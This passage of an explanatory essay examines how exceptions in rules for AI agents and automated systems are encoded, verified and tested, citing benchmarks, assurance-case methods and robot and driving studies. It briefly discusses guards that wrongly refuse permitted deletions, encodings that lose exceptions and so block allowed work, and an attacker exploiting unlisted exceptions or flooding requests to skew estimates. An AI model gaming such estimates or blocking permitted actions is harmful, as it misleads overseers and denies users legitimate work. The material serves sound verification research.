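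The company wrote r1 to r4 in that order, so "later wins" reproduces all the priorities the company chose. But the principle also ranks r4 above r3, a priority nobody chose. And if a manager sends round a reminder of r1, r1 becomes the latest rule and overrides the owner's power to approve deletions. The principle suits an assistant that tracks one person's wishes, because people change their minds, better than it suits a company where an owner, a legal department and a court all issue rules.

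Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use changing norms to control an agent's plans. The agent carries out a plan only if it can prove that the person concerned would permit it. A duty merely makes an act permissible, so r4 would allow a deletion but never prompt one. When the system forbids acts by default, a ban defeats a permission in two situations:

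1. The ban came later and covers every act that the permission covers.
2. The ban covers only some of those acts, and it doesn't matter which norm came first.

The verdict on the disputed record depends on how the company writes the norms. Each norm has an act and a context, and only the acts matter in the comparison. If both acts are "delete a record", with the hold and the order as contexts, the acts are identical and r4 takes precedence because it is newer. If the acts are "delete a record under a hold" and "delete a record under an order", they only overlap, and the ban takes precedence. A drafter could easily choose one of these encodings without noticing the difference.

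The researchers tested the method in SocialBot, a chat agent that learns users' preferences and privacy wishes. In one dialogue, Plato forbids it to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected reply is a refusal. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues, which covered every type of conflict. Because the researchers supplied the expected answers, the results are good evidence that the software follows their rules but weak evidence that the rules match what people mean. The tests covered only one kind of act, and the method follows only one person's norms at a time.

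### A robot arm whose rules change mid-run

A new rule can put an agent in violation before the agent has acted. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, using a simulated robot arm that pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide. The cube has to reach the cell opposite its starting point, and a defeasible deontic rule forbids the centre cell. An exception applies if the cube first visits a yellow cell without having crossed the centre, in which case a sign turns green and the cube may enter. A further rule, with the same structure as r1 and its duty to restore, requires the arm to keep the cube out of the centre and to move it out if it is there anyway.

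The arm isn't given the cube's position. A learned model predicts the result of each push from camera images and the arm's own position, and a second component extracts the cube's position from that prediction. The logic then determines whether that position is legal, and the planner discards pushes that would lead to an illegal one. The researchers ran eight tasks with 50 variations each, or 400 episodes per agent. They counted an episode as compliant if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

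The law-abiding agent complied in 64.7% of episodes, 5.9 times as often as an agent that ignored the law. It completed only 66.2% of tasks, while the other agent completed almost all of them. Compliance rose to 93% when the law-abiding agent used the cube's true positions instead of the learned readings. Most of the failures therefore came from misperception, and those in the remaining 7% of episodes reflect limits of the planner and the simulated environment. The average prediction error was 3.1 cm, but one prediction in a hundred was off by 19 cm or more, which is wider than a cell. When the agent added a 4 cm safety margin around the cube, compliance reached 88.7% and task success also rose.

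In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule at the third time step that required the cube to return to its starting cell. They also reset the sign, which ended any permission to enter the centre. At that moment the cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 episodes. In 112 of these, a green sign had given it permission to be there, which the reset revoked. In the other 40, it was already in violation or entered at that moment. Following the duty to leave, the cube reached a legal cell by the next time step in 114 of the 152 episodes (75%). It later returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 episodes.

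The repair duty worked because the drafters had written it before the change. A company that revokes a permission while an agent is using it needs a similar rule. For example, if a new hold arrives halfway through an approved purge, the agent should stop and restore what it has already deleted.

Repair duties also depend on accurate perception. In the main experiment, the law-abiding agent received 129 orders to move the cube out of the centre, but for 68 of those the cube wasn't in the centre. Because the software logs the rule and facts behind each verdict, Waldner and colleagues could trace these errors to perception. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

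Measured compliance also depended on how "in the cell" was defined. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same episodes under several readings of the ban on the centre cell. With the formal rule unchanged, compliance was 65.5% if no part of the cube could cross the cell at any point, and 97.8% if only the resting position of the cube's centre counted. These results come from a simulation with one inserted rule, so the rates are weak evidence about other systems, but any rule set that takes its facts from sensors can fail in the same ways.

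### How many exceptions remain unseen

The company can estimate how often new types of exception will turn up, even though it can't list them in advance. Suppose it has reviewed 10,000 deletion requests, sorted the exceptions into types, and found 12 types that occurred exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next request brings a new type at 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

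To see why, let pᵢ be the chance that a request brings exception type i, and assume that requests are independent and that these chances stay fixed. Request number n brings a new type if that type was absent from the n − 1 requests before it. The chance of this is:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

A type occurs exactly once in n requests if one of the n brings it and the other n − 1 don't. The expected number of such types is therefore:

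Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing the second sum by n gives the first. The number of types seen once, divided by n, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the chance that request n was new. The chance that the next request will be new is lower by at most 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

At 1,000 requests a day, the agent would meet about one new type of exception a day at first. The count of twelve is small and could easily have been 6 or 18 by chance, so the true rate might be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.2%. The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing types, because a rate of 0.12% could come from a hundred rare exceptions or a hundred thousand much rarer ones.

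The derivation fails if conditions change. Before the first erasure order, no number of past requests could have shown how often such orders would come. A new law or product can also make an exception common suddenly. Requests also aren't independent when they arrive in clusters, such as the forty that one lawsuit may produce in a week.

The estimate is unreliable against an adversary. Someone who discovers an unlisted exception to r2, such as an approval the owner gave under threat, can use it in the next request. The chance of a new exception is then close to 1, regardless of the history. An attacker could also submit thousands of ordinary requests to lower the estimate.

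Even under stable conditions, the company counts only the exceptions that somebody notices. If the guard wrongly refuses a deletion and nobody complains, the company records it as an ordinary refusal. The count also depends on how finely reviewers divide exceptions into types, such as whether they treat a foreign court order as its own type. And the estimate gives a harmless oversight the same weight as the loss of evidence in a lawsuit.

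### Must a safety argument be indefeasible?

Engineers often justify a critical system with an *assurance case*, a tree of claims in which evidence supports the lowest claims and these support the ones above. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) require this argument to be *indefeasible*. The engineers must have dealt with every objection they identified, and be sure that "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Some doubts may stay unresolved if the engineers have examined them and consciously accepted them.

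Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of the argument to be deductive as far as possible. If a step goes through a list of hazards one by one, the argument also needs evidence that the list is complete. For a rule set, the evidence must show that no exception is missing, which is close to Holton's premise "that's it". Without such evidence, whoever writes the argument has to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

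They also ask whether evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Let *e* be the certificate for r1 to r3, and let *c* be the claim that r1 to r4 never permit deletion under a hold. The company has the old certificate whether or not *c* is true, so both probabilities are 1 and the measure is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion about a test method that engineers validated only against an earlier version of a system. The old certificate regains its value if the company also shows that r4 never beats r3.

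The demand is hard to meet for rules with open-ended exceptions. Bloomfield and Rushby write that an argument is no longer indefeasible when there may be unknown doubts, and a Good–Turing estimate of 0.12% is evidence that such doubts exist. The company could treat the estimate as a known doubt and accept it, if a wrong verdict in about one request in 800 would do little harm. This works only while the estimate is reliable, which it isn't against an adversary.

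A single open objection can also undermine the whole argument because, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported until somebody refutes the objection. If each new exception were an objection to the top claim, a company that found one every day would almost never have a valid safety argument. Narrower claims help because fewer exceptions count against them. For example, a deletion that the guard wrongly refuses is not an objection to the claim that "the guard never allows deletion under a hold".

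A more lenient approach lets confidence grow as people resolve objections. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes *Baconian probability*, which records how many of the listed objections a team has resolved, such as 8 out of 10. This measure doesn't define how much confidence each resolved objection adds, and a team could improve its score by listing objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" objections.

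Software can help check the reasoning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) analyses assurance cases in Bloomfield and Rushby's style with an answer set programming engine. But people still have to judge whether the list of objections is complete and notice when an old answer no longer applies. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the assumptions behind each objection, so that a change of context prompts a new review. The company would write "no rule for deletion beats r3" beside the certificate for r3, so anyone who proposed r4 > r3 would know the certificate had to be redone.

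## How accurately written exceptions are turned into formal ones

A certificate for the deletion rules is reliable only if the rules were encoded correctly, and the encoding may leave out the legal hold or attach it to the wrong rule.

Suppose the written policy puts r1 to r3 in one sentence: "The agent must not delete customer records unless the owner approves, except for records under a legal hold." The last phrase could limit the owner's power to approve, as r3 does, or it could limit the ban, which would let the agent delete held records without approval.

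| Facts about the record | "Except" limits the approval | "Except" limits the ban |
|---|---|---|
| no approval, no hold | forbidden | forbidden |
| approval, no hold | permitted | permitted |
| hold, with or without approval | forbidden | permitted |

Both readings are consistent, and the grammar allows either. A lawyer would choose the first, because a legal hold exists to preserve evidence.

### Finding an exception and attaching it

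*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces NormBench, a benchmark that measures how well language models recover this kind of structure. Its 2,290 items come from Chinese laws and local policies, official English translations of 500 Chinese provisions, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and corporate policies. For each item, a model must produce a tree in which every part points to the words it came from.

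As in L4, the trees replace "unless" with an explicit condition on the general branch that its exception does not apply. On the first reading, the company's sentence becomes three branches: no approval (forbidden), approval without a hold (permitted) and approval with a hold (forbidden).

Only one branch can apply to any record, so the result doesn't depend on priorities. If two overlapping provisions have different outcomes and the text doesn't rank them, the annotators mark the passage as ambiguous instead of choosing one. They would do this for r3 and r4.

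In passages that contained exceptions, the leading general-purpose models recovered 55% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 64% (Claude Opus 4.5) of them. The same models averaged 72% to 78% over all passages, but that average is misleading because a simple trained parser scored 84% on it while recovering about 2% of the exceptions.

Attaching each part to the right place was harder. Chen and colleagues measure this with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model either misses correct links or adds wrong ones. The leading models scored between 0.22 and 0.25 overall, and less when exceptions had exceptions of their own:

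| Model | No exception | One exception | Nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The fall in accuracy remained when Chen and colleagues compared passages of similar length, so they attribute it to the nesting. The company's sentence belongs in the last column because it contains both "unless" and "except".

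The score of 0.22 counts every link in a tree, and a link can fail because the model marked slightly different words, so it doesn't mean that models put 78% of exceptions under the wrong rule. Models reproduced the overall shape of the nested trees much better than the links to the text. A more practical figure comes from the annotators, who started from drafts by a strong language model. In an audit, they accepted 80 of 200 drafts without structural changes, and a quarter of the drafts with nested exceptions.

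People also find the task hard. The six annotators had legal training, and two of them worked independently on each complex passage. They agreed on the attachments 65.9% of the time on the first pass and 86.8% after adjudication, which suggests that many of the differences were slips that a second look could fix. A company could likewise have two people encode its policy separately, then examine every case where the encodings give different verdicts.

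Translation adds another source of error. When three models parsed the same provision in Chinese and in its official English version, the best scored only 0.38 for matching structure. A company that encodes its policy from two language versions could therefore end up with two different rule sets.

The models in these tests date from late 2025. A later experiment with GPT-6-Luna, described below, gives better results on a different task.

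### Does it help to write a program?

A model can also apply a written rule without encoding it first. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each task supplies the rules and the facts, and the model either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, which a solver runs.

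The main comparison used 251 hard tasks. For tax and baggage amounts, the table gives the percentage of answers correct to within a dollar. For yes-or-no questions, it gives an average F1 score out of 100, where guessing on a balanced set would score about 50.

| Hard tasks | Best direct answers | Best results with Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 32.1 | 46.8 |
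| Amount of tax | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Tax law, yes or no | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The large gain on baggage fees came from OpenAI's o3, which had worked examples of Prolog programs in its prompt. The direct prompts had no worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Prolog. Without examples, seven of the eight models did worse on baggage fees with Prolog than without it. On housing law, Prolog helped all eight models even without examples, though none did better than guessing would on a balanced set. The differences on the other three sets are within the margin of error, because each set has only 28 to 35 tasks.

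Many of the faulty programs ran normally but returned a wrong answer. Dou and colleagues examined the tasks that three OpenAI models failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of those errors came from applying the wrong rule. This category includes any wrong statute or subsection, so it doesn't show how many were missed exceptions.

An exception can also be lost when its rule fails to compile. *LOGicalThought*, a system by Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has a language model write defeasible rules and discards those that don't compile. If r3 were missing a bracket, only r1 and r2 would survive, and the program would permit deleting an approved record under a hold. Nananukul and colleagues acknowledge that discarding rules may remove important information. They therefore give the surviving rules to a language model for the final judgement instead of relying only on what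 the program derives, but those rules would still not include r3.

### A clinical policy with a perfect block rate

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) applies automatic translation to an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers wrote the policy with the help of GPT-5.2 and hand-coded 23 of its rules.

In the new pipeline, Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar policies from the text and the descriptions of the agent's tools. Cedar's software rejects policies that have errors, contradict each other or can never apply. A second model then checks whether the policies match the text, and the first model revises them. Mondl and colleagues also added rules that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from the earlier researchers' software.

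In tests on recordings of agents at work, the policies blocked every run that included an attempt to write to a patient's record. There were 89 such runs among 300 on ordinary tasks with basic web tools, and 34 in a set of adversarial tasks.

A policy that forbade every write would have scored the same. The generated policies come close to this, because rule 5.1 forbids any write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. If a recording lacks this exchange, rule 5.1 blocks every write in it, regardless of the other rules. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for the confirmation and trying again, but a recorded agent can't.

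An encoding can even get a higher block rate by losing an exception. Suppose the database agent attempts 100 deletions, 60 without the owner's approval and 40 with it, and none of the records is under a hold. A correct encoding of r1 to r3 blocks the 60 unapproved deletions, while one that has lost r2 blocks all 100, including the 40 that the company wanted to allow. To distinguish actions that violate the policy from those blocked only because an exception is missing, somebody has to decide what the written policy requires in each run, and the test has to include runs in which an exception applies.

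Comments in the published code describe two such cases. The policy allows an urgent order if the user asks for one. An early version of the encoding blocked urgent orders even then, but the published version restores the exception. For duplicate entries, the written policy requires the agent to confirm whether the user wants a new entry, but the encoding forbids all duplicates because the recordings contain no sign of such a confirmation. The developers documented this omission, but it would look like stricter enforcement in the block rate.

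The test also can't show that the policies catch every violation. Mondl and colleagues write that their block rate is consistently higher than the rate of unsafe runs in the earlier study, but their table contradicts this for the basic tools. With those tools, the policies blocked 30.3% of ordinary runs, while the earlier researchers rated 39.0% unsafe. If both figures describe the same 300 runs, the policies let through at least 26 that the earlier researchers considered unsafe.

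### Checking a policy against an approved target

The software checks in that pipeline look for general faults, such as a policy that can never apply. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a system that also checks whether a Cedar policy meets each written requirement. It works in four steps:

1. A model proposes which requests each sentence limits and writes a short Cedar condition for each requirement.
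2. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
3. Software combines the approved pieces into *floors*, the requests that the final policy must allow, and *ceilings*, the most that it may allow.
4. A model writes the policy, and Cedar's solver compares it with the floors and ceilings.

For r1 to r3, the floor and the ceiling would both be the deletions of approved records without a hold. If the model omitted the hold, the solver would return an approved record under a hold as a counterexample, and the model would have to tighten the policy. If it omitted the owner's approval, the policy would refuse deletions that the floor requires, and the model would have to loosen it.

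In the first step, the reviewer has to check that each exception applies to the right permissions. In the paper's example, band members and the producer may download a musician's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo, so the embargo has to limit both permissions. The reviewer also has to check the vocabulary. If the encoding treats "band member" as a general job title, members of any band can download the tracks, and no later check can detect the error.

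Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 requirements for which they had a correct policy. A policy counted as right only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one. GPT-6-Luna got 132 right (66%) when it wrote policies directly and 178 (89%) with AutoCedar. These figures aren't comparable with the NormBench scores, because they measure what a policy does, while NormBench measures which words the model marked. The requirements were also easier to read than most real documents, because a language model had written them from structured specifications.

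Three of the 200 runs didn't finish. The other 197 policies all passed their own checks, but 19 of them differed from the correct policy, in every case because the approved target was wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denies. Losing an exception to a permission, such as r3, would have this effect. A company that relied on the solver's result would have deployed about one policy in twelve with a valid proof but unintended permissions.

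The system did better on requirements from three real software projects. Its vocabulary could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. This test is less strict because a policy can decide the sampled requests correctly and still be wrong about others. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet measured how well the system works when people review the pieces.

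### Overtaking rules encoded by experts

People encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, by hand in defeasible deontic logic. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, give rule 140 as an example. It forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. The encoding has the same structure as r1 and r2:

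```
r140:    ⇒ [F] overtake
r140exc: clear_view, can_overtake_safely ⇒ [P] overtake
r140exc > r140
```

Here [F] stands for a prohibition and [P] for a permission.

The exception is easy to encode, but a computer also has to determine whether the view is clear and whether overtaking is safe. For this, the researchers wrote 694 database queries that retrieve speeds, positions and lane markings from a driving simulator, and the software compares the results with thresholds from traffic research. Because the simulator supplies exact positions, it avoids the perception errors that were the main problem in the robot-arm trial.

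A test of the system used 40 simulated overtaking manoeuvres. Sixteen were clearly legal or clearly illegal, and 24 were close to a threshold. If the safe distance was 10 metres, for example, a clear case might have a gap of 1 or 20 metres and a borderline case a gap of 9 or 11. Thirty-two licensed drivers, including eight driving instructors, watched videos of the manoeuvres and made 400 judgements. They agreed with the system in about 85% of clear cases and 59% of borderline ones.

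The researchers expected agreement of about 50% on borderline cases because people find these hard to judge. But a badly placed threshold could produce the same figure. If drivers considered anything under 20 metres unsafe, they would reject gaps of both 9 and 11 metres, agreeing with the system about the first but not the second, which is again 50%. Reporting agreement separately for each side of the threshold would distinguish the two explanations.

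Some disagreements came from the drivers' mistakes. Several drivers, including instructors, called a manoeuvre illegal because the car overtook on the left, which is lawful in Queensland in some situations. The system is also stricter than a person watching a video. It checks the rules every 0.05 seconds and classifies the whole manoeuvre as illegal if any check fails. In one example, a car broke a rule at one of 222 checks.

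The study compares verdicts on manoeuvres, so it doesn't directly test whether the encoding matches the text of the rules. A later paper shows why that needs a separate check. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, quote rule 143(1) as forbidding drivers to pass certain vehicles on the left "unless" the vehicle is turning left and signalling. Their encoding applies the ban only when the vehicle is turning left and signalling, which reverses the quoted rule. The parallel rule for passing on the right suggests that the quotation is wrong and the encoding right, but the logic works equally well with either version.

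Bhuiyan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several coders formalised the same rules in very different ways. The coders agreed much more after they adopted common names and a shared method.

### Errors that a machine can find

Solvers like those used with Cedar and L4 can find some encoding errors from the rules alone, such as an exception that never applies or a conflict like the one between r3 and r4.

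A program can find a missing guard if it has a record of which guards should be there. NormBench's validator, for instance, requires every exception that somebody has marked in the text to appear in the tree as a guard. Searching the text for words like "unless" and "except" can reveal exceptions that nobody marked, but it misses some. In the company's original list, r3 reads "The agent must not delete records under a legal hold", which is an exception to r2 but contains neither word.

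An exception attached to the wrong rule may produce no visible error. In the second reading of the company's sentence, every rule can apply and no two conflict. A solver will find the mistake only if someone has separately stated a property that the rules violate, such as "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold". Preferably, someone other than the person who encoded the rules should state the property, because a single misreading could otherwise affect both.

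| Error | Can a machine find it? |
|---|---|
| An exception that can never apply | Yes, from the rules alone |
| Two rules with opposite verdicts on one record | Yes, from the rules alone |
| A missing guard | Yes, if somebody marked the exception or stated a property that needs it |
| An exception attached to the wrong rule | Only if it violates a stated property |
| A wrong threshold for "safe" or "clear" | Only by comparison with human judgements or other outside evidence |
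| An exception absent from the text | No |

The last row includes the intruder who is copying addresses. Even a perfect translation of the company's policy would leave this intruder out. A reviewer who knows the policy's purpose might notice the gap, but would then be criticizing the policy, not its encoding.

An encoder can at least leave a place for such exceptions. In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Galileo Sartor and Adam Wyner encode parts of the British Highway Code and propose a general term for abnormal situations, much like McCarthy's. Either a listed exception or a justification supplied by the vehicle at the time can satisfy it. For example, a car might pass a red light to make room for an ambulance, and a separate program would later decide whether to penalise it. A machine can check that the term appears in the right rules, but not which situations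 should count as abnormal. Judging afterwards suits traffic penalties better than actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a record that has no backup.
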